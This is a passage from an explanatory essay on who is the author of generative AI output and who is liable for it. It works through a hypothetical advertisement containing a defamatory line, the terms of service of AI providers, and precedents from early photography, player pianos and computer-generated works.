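# Who Is the Author of AI Output, and Who Is Liable for It

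## Authorship and liability: the two legal questions

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or code (the output) when a person gives them an instruction (the prompt). People use them to write advertisements, court filings, songs and software, and courts in several countries have had to settle two questions about the output. The first is whether anybody counts as its author. The second is who is liable when it harms someone, for example by copying an artist's picture or falsely accusing someone of a crime.

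Authorship determines whether the output is protected by copyright and who first owns that copyright. Without copyright, a competitor can usually copy the output for free. Liability determines whom a court can order to stop, to pay compensation or, if the act is a crime, to pay a fine or go to prison. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the same party should take both the credit and the blame.

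### What copyright protects

Copyright gives its owner control over the copying, distribution and adaptation of a work, in most countries for the author's lifetime and several decades after. The work must be original, but it need not be new or good. In the United States, a work is original if the author made it independently and made at least a small creative choice. An alphabetical list of telephone subscribers fails that test, and an ordinary holiday snapshot normally passes. Courts in the European Union ask whether the work reflects its author's own free and creative choices. Under the human authorship requirement, American courts also insist that the author be a human being.

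Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a fox mending a bicycle, but copying one painter's particular fox, with its pose, lighting and arrangement on the page, requires permission. This distinction is awkward to apply to generative AI because a short prompt looks a lot like an idea, while most of the expression appears only in the output.

Being the author is also different from owning the copyright. The author is the person whose creative contribution makes the work protectable, and the owner is whoever holds the rights now, such as an heir or a publisher who bought them. American law treats the employer as the author of what staff create as part of their jobs, while German law treats the employee as the author and gives the employer rights of use. A contract can transfer a copyright but cannot create one where the law recognises none.

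### Kinds of liability

A person is directly liable for a wrong that the law treats as their own act, such as printing and selling a pirated book. A person is secondarily liable for helping, inducing or failing to stop someone else's wrong, as when a market owner knowingly rents stalls to sellers of pirated discs.

Liability can also be either fault-based or strict. Fault-based liability requires intent or carelessness, as when a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. Strict liability requires neither, so the maker of a defective kettle can owe compensation for a burn no matter how careful the factory was. American copyright law imposes strict liability, so a person who copies a protected picture in good faith still infringes, though good faith can reduce the damages. American defamation law generally requires some fault.

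### From prompt to output

A text model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many image generators start from random visual noise and turn it into a picture in a series of steps guided by the prompt. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce a fox facing left one time and a fox facing right the next. The user writes the prompt, chooses which result to keep and decides what to do with it. The deployer is a person or firm that uses the system in its own work or puts it before the public, such as an airline with a chatbot. It chooses the system's standing instructions and reference documents, and decides who checks the answers. The provider develops the system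 or offers it under its own name, and chooses the training data, model, safety filters and default settings. Unless the user edits the result, none of them picks the individual words or lines the way a writer or an illustrator does.

### One advertisement, two complaints

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks an AI tool for an advertisement with a picture of a fox mending a bicycle by lamplight and a few lines on why people should avoid bad mechanics. The tool returns a picture and four lines of text, one of which is a warning about Daniel Hale, a real mechanic in the same town, with the false claim that he has a conviction for fraud. The owner skims the text and puts the advertisement on the shop's website. A week later, a rival shop copies the fox for a leaflet, and Hale's lawyer sends a letter. The owner is the user, and the shop is also a deployer because it used the tool in its own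 business.

To win its complaint against the rival in an American court, the shop would have to prove that it owns a valid copyright in the picture and that the rival copied original expression from it. The copying is obvious, so the case depends on whether a copyright exists. The owner supplied the ideas of a fox, a bicycle and a lamp, and the tool produced the fur, the posture and the fall of the shadows. If a court finds that no human chose enough of the expression, the rival may keep its leaflet.

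Hale's complaint against the shop involves none of this. He has to show a false statement of fact about him that reached at least one other person and damaged his reputation. In the United States he also has to show fault, which for a private person usually means at least carelessness. He does not have to prove who composed the sentence, though that can matter as evidence of fault, because someone who invents a conviction knows it is false, while the owner could say that the tool seemed reliable. But an owner who skims an accusation of fraud against a named neighbour and publishes it without checking is in a weak position to deny carelessness.

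The shop's copyright claim against the rival and Hale's defamation claim against the shop depend on different facts. The copyright test concerns who shaped the expression while the work was being made, while the defamation test mostly concerns who published the statement and with how much care. If the owner had drawn the fox by hand and used the tool only for the text, the shop would very probably win against the rival, and Hale's case would be just as strong. Hale would have no case if the owner had deleted the line about him before publishing, but that would not affect the shop's claim to the fox.

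An illustrator might also enter the dispute if she recognised her own drawing of a fox in the picture. Hale might prefer to sue the provider because it has more money than the bicycle shop, but would then have to argue that the provider itself communicated the accusation when the tool returned it to the owner.

### What the providers' contracts say about output

Before using the tool, the owner will have accepted the provider's terms of service, and those terms deal with both ownership and responsibility.

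Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output as between the user and the company, and OpenAI transfers to the user all its right, title and interest in it, "if any". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) qualifies its transfer with the same two words. Both companies therefore hand over whatever rights they may have, without promising that they have any. Google's general *Terms of Service* (2026) makes no transfer; the company states only that it "won't claim ownership" of original content that its services generate. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output and that its transfer to one user does not cover theirs. So if the rival had typed its own prompt and received a near-identical fox, the shop's contract would give the shop no claim to that picture.

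Ownership and credit are also separate under these contracts. OpenAI forbids users to represent output as human-generated when it was not, and Google forbids them to mislead others into thinking that a human created it. Even if the shop owns any rights in the fox, it may not tell customers that an illustrator drew it.

OpenAI also makes users responsible for prompts and output, and tells them to check output for accuracy before they share it. Its *Service terms* (2026) make a deployer who builds a customised version of ChatGPT for others solely responsible, as between the deployer and OpenAI, for output that draws on the deployer's own content and configuration.

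This is the industry's normal practice. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as they stood in November 2025, from the position of a consumer in the European Union. Two annotators coded each service's documents against 59 questions, and an adjudicator helped them resolve disagreements. All six companies made the user liable for the output, and none accepted liability for it. None explained how a user could control the way a prompt turns into an output that breaks the rules. Pandit and colleagues find this hard to justify, since the output depends on both the prompt and a model that the company alone determines. Their objection is strong for output that a user could not have foreseen or checked, but weaker for the bicycle shop, whose owner had the accusation on the screen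 and chose to publish it. The study measured what companies write in their contracts, which can differ from what a court would enforce.

Some contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's costs if a third person sues. For ordinary accounts, the user makes this promise to the provider. Anthropic requires it from every consumer under its American terms. OpenAI and Google require it only from businesses and organisations, and Google limits it to claims over unlawful use or breach of its terms. The bicycle shop is a business, so if it made the advertisement on an ordinary ChatGPT account and Hale sued OpenAI, OpenAI could seek its costs from the shop.

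AI companies, in turn, promise larger paying customers limited protection against legal claims. OpenAI will cover claims that output infringes intellectual property, including copyright, for customers who use its models through its programming interface or its Enterprise products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offers paying business customers similar cover, including for claims about the data Anthropic used for training. Google Cloud also covers claims about both output and training data, and its *Generative AI Indemnified Services* lists the products that qualify, including Gemini in Google's office software.

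OpenAI withdraws its cover if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, switched off or ignored the safety features, had no right to use the material in the prompt, or modified the output. It also excludes trademark claims over output that a customer uses in trade, such as in an advertisement. A shop that crops the fox and adds a slogan may therefore lose its protection against the illustrator. Anthropic's exception for modified output is narrower, and removes cover only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes.

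None of these promises to customers would help the shop against Hale, because they cover only intellectual property claims, not defamation. A plausible commercial reason for excluding defamation is that a customer can find out whether a sentence about Hale is true, but can hardly compare a picture with everything in the training data.

### Why the contract does not bind an outsider

Hale never agreed to any of this, and two parties cannot sign away the rights of a third. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule to an employment dispute in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). Eric Baker, a Waffle House grill operator, had agreed to settle any dispute about his job through private arbitration. Waffle House fired him soon after he had a seizure at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, then sued the company in court and asked for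 back pay and damages on Baker's behalf. Waffle House invoked the arbitration agreement. The Court ruled for the agency by six votes to three, partly because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. A statute gave the agency its own power to sue, which made the case easier. Still, Hale's position is simpler than the agency's, since he would be suing over his own injury and has signed nothing.

So the provider can't defend itself against Hale with the clause that makes the shop responsible for its output. It also can't rely on the cap on damages, which OpenAI sets at the greater of $100 and the past year's fees. If Hale won against the provider, the provider would have to pay him and could then try to recover the money from the shop under the contract's indemnity. If the shop had no money, the provider would bear the loss.

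The same rule works against the shop in its dispute over the fox. The rival is also an outsider to the contract, so a clause in which the provider agrees that the shop owns the output places no duty on the rival. The shop can rely only on the rights that copyright law gives it.

Even between the parties, contract terms have limits. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for Europe expressly preserved the company's liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and Google acknowledges that users have some legal rights that no contract can restrict.

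One complication is that many injured people will have their own accounts. OpenAI has its American users agree to arbitrate any claim relating to its services unless they opt out within 30 days. If Hale used ChatGPT to plan his holidays, OpenAI could argue that he had already agreed to arbitrate a claim about what the system wrote for a stranger. He would reply that his holiday planning has nothing to do with the shop's advertisement, and it is unclear who would win.

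## The camera: Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde

The bicycle shop may lose its claim to the fox because a machine supplied most of the picture. Portrait photographers faced the same objection in the nineteenth century, and the leading American answer is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884).

Oscar Wilde, then 27 and starting a lecture tour of the United States, sat for Napoleon Sarony in New York in January 1882. Sarony was one of the country's best-known portraitists. *Copyright's Response to Photography* (Farley, 2004) describes a studio that filled a building on Union Square, with props including armour, stuffed birds, a crocodile and an Egyptian mummy. The session produced 27 pictures, and Sarony registered eleven of them for copyright. In No. 18, Wilde sits in a velvet suit and knee breeches with a book in one hand, resting his head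 on the other.

The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed No. 18 on trade cards, small advertisements for shops. According to *Oscar Wilde Sarony Trade Card Law Suit*, on the website Oscar Wilde in America, the firm made 30,000 cards for a New York department store and was about to deliver another 100,000 to a store in Chicago. The trial court counted 85,000 copies and awarded Sarony $600 for those and the printing plates, and $10 for copies still in the firm's possession.

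### The argument that a photograph has no author

The Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights in their writings, and Congress had extended that protection to photographs. Burrow-Giles argued that Congress had no power to do this, because a photograph is neither a writing nor the work of an author. On this view, a painter or an engraver gives form to an idea, while a photographer only operates a device that transfers an existing scene to a plate, and the best photograph is the most accurate one. The inventors of the chemicals and the machinery might deserve patents, but the operator added nothing original. At most, the company argued in its brief, "the true author is the sun" (quoted from the court record in Subotnik, 2016, *The Author Was Not an Author*). The company also attributed the picture's value to Wilde's fame, arguing that nobody would buy a portrait of an unknown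 labourer in the same pose.

The Court first considered the constitutional wording. Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790 and engravings in 1802, so "writings" had never meant only books. The early statutes probably omitted photographs because photography did not exist yet. The justices took an author to be the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and writings to include any form that gives visible expression to an author's ideas.

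This meant that a photograph could have an author. The Court relied on the trial court's findings to decide that No. 18 did have one. According to those findings, Sarony worked from his own mental conception. Before the shutter opened, he posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, gave the figure graceful outlines, arranged the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. Farley points out that the same wording appears in Sarony's brief, and that the Court analysed the facts no further. The decision is therefore good authority that arranging a scene can make someone an author, but much weaker evidence of who arranged this one.

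The Court also declined to decide whether every photograph has an author, saying only that the company's account of a merely mechanical process "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph". It added that no official examined a work's originality before registration, so a photographer who sued had to be ready to prove that the work was original. A family snapshot that no one had staged or directed might well have failed.

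### How later judges lowered the bar

In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), the Supreme Court considered three circus posters that a rival printer had copied. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned that people "trained only to the law" should not judge the worth of pictures, and doubted that Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings would have been sure of protection when they were new. Copyright required only something personal to the maker, and Holmes thought even handwriting had that quality. After *Bleistein*, a photographer no longer needed to show that a picture was graceful or harmonious.

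Judge Learned Hand went further in *Jewelers' Circular Publishing Co. v. Keystone Publishing Co.* (1921), a dispute over a directory of jewellers' trade marks. He reasoned that even the simplest photograph bears some personal influence of its author, and that the Copyright Act of 1909 protected photographs regardless of how much personality they contained. On that reading, the question the Court had left open in 1884 hardly mattered any more.

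Judges then had to decide what makes an unstaged photograph creative. In *Temple Island Collections v New English Teas*, summarised in New Law Journal's *Copyright* (2012), an English court said that a photograph can be original because of its angle, light, exposure and effects, because the photographer created the scene, or because the photographer was in the right place at the right time. Sarony's case rested mostly on his creation of the scene, while a news photographer depends on angle and timing.

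Some photographs still fail the originality test for copyright. *Copyright Work in Modern Photography* (McCutcheon, 2021) gives American examples, including pictures of car parts, pictures of Chinese dishes and faithful reproductions of paintings. Reproducing a painting faithfully can take considerable skill, but the photographer is trying to add nothing to it.

### Owner, operator, sitter and camera maker

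Sarony owned the studio and also directed the sitting, so the American judges did not have to choose between an owner and a director. English judges had faced that choice seven months earlier. The London Stereoscopic Company had sent an employee to photograph the touring Australian cricketers and registered its owners as the picture's authors, as the New Zealand Herald's *Important Question of Copy Right* reported in 1883. The owners sued a photographer named Jackson for pirating the picture.

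The owners lost *Nottage v. Jackson* because they had registered themselves as authors. The Court of Appeal looked for the person who had effectively caused the picture. In a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted with approval, Sir William Brett, a senior judge with the title Master of the Rolls, described that person as the one who superintended the arrangement and put the people in position. The employee had done that, while the owners had stayed in London.

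The ruling alarmed the trade. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that within days an MP named Macfarlane warned of "wholesale piracy" if studios could not use paid staff without forfeiting their copyright. His complaint was about ownership, which a legislature can settle without pretending that an absent studio owner composed the picture. American law has since taken the other approach and treats the employer as the author.

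The portrait of Wilde also had a camera operator. Sarony regularly employed Benjamin Richardson for this work. Farley finds no evidence that Sarony directed Richardson on technical choices such as framing, focus or the moment of exposure. A modern court would look at those choices first in a news photograph, yet nobody argued that Richardson was an author.

Wilde is a more awkward candidate for authorship. He carefully cultivated his public image, and Farley doubts that he simply submitted to Sarony's whims. Subotnik attributes the Court's silence about Wilde to the fact that neither side stood to gain by raising his possible authorship. Sarony wanted to be the sole author, and Burrow-Giles would have needed permission even if Wilde were an author. Wilde had also sold Sarony the exclusive right to make and publish his portrait in the United States.

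A defendant did raise the point in *Falk v. Donaldson* (1893), over a photograph of the actress Julia Marlowe in costume. The defence argued that it was absurd to think the photographer, Benjamin Falk, had taught a trained actress how to pose. The judge admitted that he could not tell how much of the artistry was Marlowe's. He still ruled for Falk, partly because Marlowe, unlike Falk, could not see how the picture would look, and so could not have known how far to turn for the light to show her to best advantage. In 1989 a federal court in Texas likewise refused to treat the sitters in ordinary studio portraits as co-authors, although Stech (2023) argues that some sitters deserve that status.

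The camera's maker has the weakest claim to authorship. The maker's design affected every photograph the camera took, but the maker didn't know that Wilde would sit for one. Even Burrow-Giles, which gave the machinery most of the credit, suggested only that the machinery's inventors might deserve patents.

### Who answered for harmful photographs

A photographer who composed a portrait was not always free to sell it. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), Jacques Max, who traded as the Photographic Co. in Rochester, England, took a Mrs Pollard's portrait and later offered copies for sale as a Christmas card. Mr Justice North permanently banned him from doing so and ordered him to pay the costs, as the Temuka Leader's *A Photographic Case* reported in 1889.

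North found that Max had broken an implied term of his contract with Pollard and breached her confidence. North also held that she owned the copyright. Under the Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862, which Christian reprints in *Law for Photographers*, the copyright in a commissioned photograph normally belonged to the customer. Max was probably the author under the test in *Nottage*, but Pollard owned the copyright, and Max was liable because of what he did with the copies.

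The contract gave people only narrow protection. During the hearing, North asked what would happen if somebody took a likeness "on the sly", and Pollard's own lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to enforce. Two Boston lawyers, Warren and Brandeis (1890), discussed that exchange in *The Right to Privacy*. Portraits had once required a sitting, they wrote, but newer cameras let a stranger take one secretly. They proposed a general right to privacy that required neither a contract nor proof of malice. It would bind the press, the photographer and "the possessor of any other modern device" for recording scenes or sounds. They placed responsibility on the people who used such devices, writing that "each man is responsible for his own acts and omissions only".

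American courts were slow to agree. Abigail Roberson sued a flour company and a box company that had circulated about 25,000 posters with her portrait, and New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three in 1902. The state legislature responded the next year by banning the use of people's pictures in advertising without their written consent. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), an Atlanta artist found his photograph in an advertisement that falsely presented him as a satisfied policyholder. The Supreme Court of Georgia recognised a right to privacy and let him sue the insurer, its agent and the photographer. Other judges kept to contract law even when, as Subotnik notes, the interest at stake was privacy. In *Douglas v. Stokes* (1912), for example, a Kentucky court held a photographer liable for making extra copies of a picture of a family's dead twins.

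The defendants in these cases were photographers, advertisers and the firms that circulated the pictures. None of the plaintiffs sued a camera maker, though makers of copying devices later faced copyright suits over what their customers did. A camera maker in 1905 had the simple defence that it had only sold a device, and that somebody else chose whom to photograph and where to publish the picture. The insurer in *Pavesich* had not taken the photograph, but it could not use that defence.

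These cases weigh against the bicycle shop, which published the accusation against Daniel Hale on its own website. They help the provider of the AI tool less than it might hope. Max's camera could not have added a false accusation to Mrs Pollard's portrait, whereas the provider's system generated the false sentence about Hale, very likely on computers the provider controlled, in response to a request that did not mention him.

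### How far a prompt resembles a photograph

Photographers have never controlled every detail of their pictures. Sarony did not have to place each thread of Wilde's velvet, because the lens recorded whatever was there. So authorship cannot be ruled out merely because the shop owner did not choose each hair of the fox.

Automation has also reduced what the photographer contributes. McCutcheon describes phone software that combines several exposures and corrects the colours, which leaves a person taking a quick snapshot with little to decide beyond framing and timing. Some of the scholars she cites conclude that copyright protects few of the photographs people now take. If they are right, comparing a prompt with a snapshot does little to support the user's claim to authorship.

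The two differ most in where the remaining detail comes from. Sarony could see Wilde, the draperies and the light before the exposure. If he moved a screen, he could predict and check how the shadows would move. A user who types "by lamplight" learns where the lamp hangs only when the picture appears, and the lamp may be somewhere else the next time the user types the same words. The user can reject the result and try again, much as Sarony picked eleven pictures out of 27, but Sarony had directed the scenes he chose from.

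Luck does not settle who the author is either. A photographer who happens to catch a bolt of lightning can own the copyright in the picture but has no claim to the bolt, and anyone nearby may photograph it too. By the same reasoning, a user who picks the best of fifty generated foxes and crops it might have a claim to the cropping, but the rival could still copy the fox. The photographer's claim weakens when somebody or something else also takes over the framing and the timing. *Causing Copyright* (Balganesh, 2017) opens with the wildlife photographer David Slater, who set up a camera for a group of monkeys and moved away. One of them pressed the button and took its own portrait. Slater had supplied the equipment and the general plan, but it is doubtful that this made him the author.

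A prompt is in some ways more like an instruction to another person than like the press of a shutter. The owners in *Nottage* chose the subject, sent somebody to photograph it and received a picture, roughly as the bicycle shop did with its fox. The court refused to call the owners authors. Sarony, by contrast, stayed in the room and adjusted the scene until it matched his idea. A user who revises a prompt hundreds of times could claim to have done the same. Jason Allen, who made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, relies on the comparison with a camera, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) denies that his prompts controlled what the picture looked like.

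## The player piano: White-Smith v. Apollo

A player piano is closer than Sarony's camera to a computer running a program, because it follows instructions that somebody prepared in advance rather than recording a scene in front of it. Around 1900, publishers and manufacturers went to court over whether a company that turned a copyrighted song into such instructions had copied the song.

### How a roll makes a piano play

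The instructions are holes in a long roll of paper. The paper moves across a bar with a row of openings, each connected by a duct to the mechanism for one note. The paper seals each opening until a hole passes over it. Air then enters the duct and triggers a pneumatic device that sounds the note. In the common household models, a person powered the piano by pumping pedals and could vary the speed and loudness while the roll ran.

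In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court described three ways to make a piano roll. In the first, an arranger read the sheet music and marked the position and size of every hole on paper. A worker then cut the holes by hand, and after corrections the factory made a master from which a machine perforated the copies for sale. In the second, the manufacturer worked from a competitor's roll. In the third, a pianist played an instrument with a device attached that perforated a roll during the performance. According to a contributor to Mechanical Music Digest, an online forum, makers arranged virtually all rolls by hand at the time.

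The composer supplied the melody, harmony and rhythm. An arranger who transferred the score faithfully needed skill but made few creative choices, much like a photographer who reproduces a painting. An arranger who added ornaments or extra voices had a better claim to have created something. A pianist who recorded a roll supplied the timing of that performance. The manufacturer put the song on rolls and sold them. The person at the pedals chose none of the notes, though the Court observed that the success of a performance depended largely on that person's skill and experience.

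The player piano's mechanism had no influence on the order of the notes. White-Smith's lawyer pointed out that the valves would work with the holes in any order, and that Apollo had put them in the composer's order. An image generator does influence the arrangement of its output. When the owner of the bicycle shop asked for a fox, nobody had laid out the picture before the system ran.

### Two songs and a million rolls

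Adam Geibel composed "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The White-Smith company acquired his rights and obtained copyright in the sheet music in 1897. The Apollo Company sold player pianos and rolls, including rolls of both songs, and White-Smith sued to stop it. The trade was large by 1902, when between 70,000 and 75,000 player pianos were in use in the United States and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls.

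Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) raises the possibility that this was a test case with a willing defendant, linked to Aeolian, the maker of the Pianola. Apollo had already won twice when it moved to dismiss the case before the Supreme Court could rule. This is suspicious but doesn't prove an arrangement.

White-Smith argued that a composer's real creation is the order of the notes, and that Apollo's own witnesses admitted copying it. Apollo answered that Congress had protected only tangible things such as printed sheets. The Court agreed with Apollo, without dissent, and defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as a pianist reads a score, though some witnesses thought it might be possible with great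 skill and patience. A contributor to Mechanical Music Digest recounts that the defence produced a scrambled roll to confuse people who had learned to read rolls.

The wording of the statute helped Apollo. It required a composer to deposit copies with the Librarian of Congress and print a copyright notice on a visible part of each one, and it made an infringer forfeit "every sheet". These rules suited paper that people read. The Court added that if rolls were copies, so were music box cylinders, which had been familiar when Congress passed the copyright acts. Lower courts had also ruled for the makers of mechanical music, and Congress had since amended the law without correcting them. The Berne Convention of 1886, an international copyright treaty that the United States had not joined, allowed people to make instruments that mechanically reproduced protected tunes. The justices doubted that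 Congress had meant to give foreign composers a right in America that Americans lacked abroad.

The test of readability is harder to defend than the reading of the statute. MacGillivray (1902), in *A Treatise Upon the Law of Copyright*, accepted that a person could decipher a roll, but thought that "no one in his senses" would use one instead of sheet music. Yet he also thought that a story in shorthand counted as a book, although reading it requires training. He was therefore asking whether people could conveniently read the thing, which says little about whether its maker should pay for the music. The Court conceded that manufacturers might be using compositions without paying for them, and left that problem to Congress. (The numerical parameters of an AI model are also unreadable to people, and a German court has since had to decide whether they can contain copies of songs.)

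### Holmes's separate opinion

Justice Holmes voted with the majority because of the earlier decisions, but thought the result too narrow. Copyright exists, he wrote, because somebody has invented a new arrangement of lines, colours, sounds or words. The protection should therefore extend to any means of reproducing that arrangement. A device that mechanically reproduced a composer's arrangement of sounds "ought to be held a copy", whether or not a person had to keep intervening while it ran. If the statute did not allow this, Holmes thought Congress should change it, unless there were other policy reasons not to.

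Holmes's reasoning about copying is strong because it focuses on what the listener hears. It does not help with a song that nobody composed, because he assumed that a person had invented the arrangement before any machine reproduced it.

### What the Court did not decide

In *White-Smith*, the Court decided whether Apollo had infringed the copyright in two songs, not who authored a piano roll. Apollo did not claim to have written "Kentucky Babe", and neither side asked the Court to rule on whether Apollo's arranger had added anything original. In *Burrow-Giles*, by contrast, the defendant had challenged Sarony's authorship. *White-Smith* is therefore not a ruling that a machine's output has no author, or that the manufacturer is the author because it escaped liability.

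The justices also left open a question of secondary liability. In 1897 Congress had introduced penalties for performing copyrighted music in public without permission. White-Smith argued that a company that sold piano rolls contributed to any infringement when a buyer played one in public. The Court said it did not need to decide whether a roll maker could be liable for a buyer's public performance, because nobody had complained of one in this case.

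The appeals court had gone further in *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co*, the decision under review, describing the machine as the thing that appropriates the author's property and publishes it by producing the sounds. That may be a fair description of the mechanics, but a machine cannot be sued. The court still had to decide whether the company that supplied the roll was liable, and it held that the company was not.

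### Boosey v. Whight and the expression marks

English judges had reached the same result when the music publisher Boosey sued George Whight over the perforations in his piano rolls. Boosey lost in 1899 and again on appeal. *1899 Pianola Copyright Ruling Cited* (Dyer, 2004) identifies Whight as Aeolian's British dealer. Lord Justice Lindley, Master of the Rolls, accepted that the rolls were in one sense copies from the sheet music, but he thought a perforated sheet that formed part of the mechanism was quite different from a page that a musician reads. In 1901 the magazine Phonogram observed that the same principle would apply to machines for making sounds generally, including those that used wax cylinders.

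Whight's rolls also carried printed directions on speed and loudness for the person operating the instrument. In the 1899 ruling, the English court held that copying these directions from the score did infringe. Cronin calls this paradoxical, since the publisher could object to the copying of secondary markings but not of the melody, harmony and rhythm. The result is a strange way to protect music, but it is consistent with the readability test, because a person reads and follows a direction such as "slower", while the holes only operate the valves.

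In *White-Smith*, the American justices mentioned that manufacturers copied expression marks onto rolls with rubber stamps, but only when describing how a roll was made. They did not rule on whether the stamped words infringed.

### The two-cent licence

Congress responded a little over a year later, in *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909). The act gave composers rights over any form of record from which the author's thought "may be read or reproduced". The words "or reproduced" removed the need for a person to be able to read the roll. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law*, this was the first recognition of mechanical reproduction rights in American copyright law.

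Congress limited the new right with a compulsory licence, which lets people use a work on fixed terms without the owner's agreement. The owner could refuse to allow any mechanical version of a song, but once the owner made, permitted or knowingly tolerated one, any other manufacturer could make its own version for a royalty of two cents a copy. If White-Smith allowed Aeolian to issue a roll of a new song, Apollo could make 10,000 rolls of it by paying $200 in royalties, even if White-Smith objected.

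The manufacturer had to pay the copyright owner a royalty and, if the owner asked for reports, declare under oath on the 20th of each month how many copies it had made in the previous month. If it failed to pay within 30 days of a written demand, a court could make it pay the owner's costs and legal fees, plus up to three times the royalty. An owner who made or licensed a mechanical version had to file a notice with the Copyright Office. If the owner didn't file, anyone accused of infringement had a complete defence.

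Payment covered making and selling the roll, but not performing it publicly for profit. Congress provided that playing a song on a coin-operated instrument counted as a public performance for profit only if the venue charged admission, so a bar with a coin-operated piano and no entry fee owed the composer nothing.

At the production levels of 1902, two cents a roll would have come to between $20,000 and $30,000 a year if every roll had qualified. Many would not have, because the right covered only music published and copyrighted after the act took effect. The reform that followed White-Smith's defeat therefore brought the company nothing for the two Geibel songs it had sued over, which dated from 1897. Foreign composers qualified only if their countries gave Americans similar rights.

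None of these terms made the manufacturer an author. The two cents bought permission to use a song, but no share in its copyright. Another section of the act allowed arrangements made with the owner's consent to be copyrighted as new works. An arranger who wanted that protection would have had to base the claim on what they had added to the song, regardless of who had paid the royalty.

Manufacturers soon wanted protection for the rolls themselves. In *Æolian Co. v. Royal Music Roll Co* (1912), Aeolian sued a company that had duplicated its rolls. Judge John Hazel, of a federal court in New York, wrote that rolls were "not strictly matters of copyright". But he held that the licence allowed a competitor to work from the sheet music, not to take the "skill and labor" of the first roll maker by duplicating its roll. Aeolian, which had permission from the songs' owners, could therefore sue.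 The ruling protected the company's investment, though Hazel did not find that anybody at Aeolian was an author. *Music Rolls and U.S. Copyright Law* (Rhodes, 2012) reproduces his temporary order from a trade paper. The order barred Royal from making rolls from Aeolian's but let it resell genuine Aeolian rolls.

### Germany's answer to the authorship question

Germany's copyright act of 1901, as amended in 1910, addressed authorship directly. It treated a performer who transferred a work to a device for mechanical reproduction through a personal performance as the equivalent of an adapter. A pianist who recorded a piece therefore had roughly the same status as someone who arranged it for other instruments. The pianist and the manufacturer still had to respect the composer's rights, because the transfer also required the composer's permission.

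The *Swiss Copyright Law of 1922* contains a similar rule for performers and extends it to people who made the transfer by punching holes or arranging pins, if their work was an artistic achievement. A roll cutter who shaped the music might therefore qualify, but one who merely followed the score would not. Both countries' rules concerned making the roll and gave no authorship to someone who pedalled it at home.

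The German rule also covered gramophone records, so even an orchestral player could hold an adapter's copyright in a recording. German lawyers called this a fictional copyright, since performing a piece is not rewriting it. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Urheberrecht und verwandte Schutzrechte* (1962), reserved the title of author for a work's creator and gave performers and record producers separate rights. Parliament passed the new law in 1965. A pianist could then control recordings of a performance without claiming to have adapted the composition.

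Congress made roll manufacturers pay without deciding whether they had created anything, and German law treated the pianist as an adapter without cancelling what anyone owed the composer. A legislature could similarly require AI providers to pay illustrators without deciding whether the bicycle shop is the author of its fox. The price would be harder to set than it was for piano rolls, because a roll contained an identifiable song and a manufacturer could count the copies it made. A provider may have trained its image generator on millions of pictures, and often no one can reliably work out how much any one picture contributed to a particular fox.

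## Computer-generated works: the British and Indian rules

By the 1960s composers could have a computer select the notes of a piece, and the U.S. Copyright Office had to decide how to treat such works. In 1965 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, said the question was whether a person was the author, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument", or whether the creative elements were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

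Congress later passed the question to the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Its *Final Report* (1978) found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship. It called a computer "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that did only what a person directed it to do. The commission knew that artificial intelligence might one day change this. But after John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's AI laboratory, wrote to the commission that year, it noted a suggestion that this was still too speculative to consider.

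CONTU concluded that the author is whoever uses the computer, provided that person makes at least a minimal creative effort when the work is produced. The people who wrote the program or compiled the data are not authors of the result, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation. This rule suited the commission's examples, such as an artist who uses a computer to fill in the frames of an animation. It suits a generative model less well, because the model can produce content that nobody directed it to produce, such as the bicycle shop tool's accusation of fraud against Daniel Hale.

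An English judge took a similar view in *Express Newspapers v. Liverpool Daily Post* (1985). The Daily Express ran a prize competition called Millionaire of the Month, based on five-letter sequences and five-by-five grids of letters. Rival papers that had used the letters argued that a computer had produced them, so they had no human author and no copyright. Hart (1988) recounts in *Copyright and computer generated works* that Mr Justice Whitford compared this to saying that a pen was the author of a written work. He found that a man named Ertel, who worked for a contractor, had carried out the operations needed to produce the sequences and that a good deal of skill and labour had gone into them, and the Express got its injunction.

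The pen is a poor comparison because this computer picked letters at random, which a pen cannot do. The court found that Ertel had worked out a system for producing the letters, even if he could not have predicted which letter would land in which square. That finding is a better basis for the decision. Hart still doubted that British law protected computer-generated works, because the copyright act then in force required a work to have an author.

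### The rule in the 1988 Act

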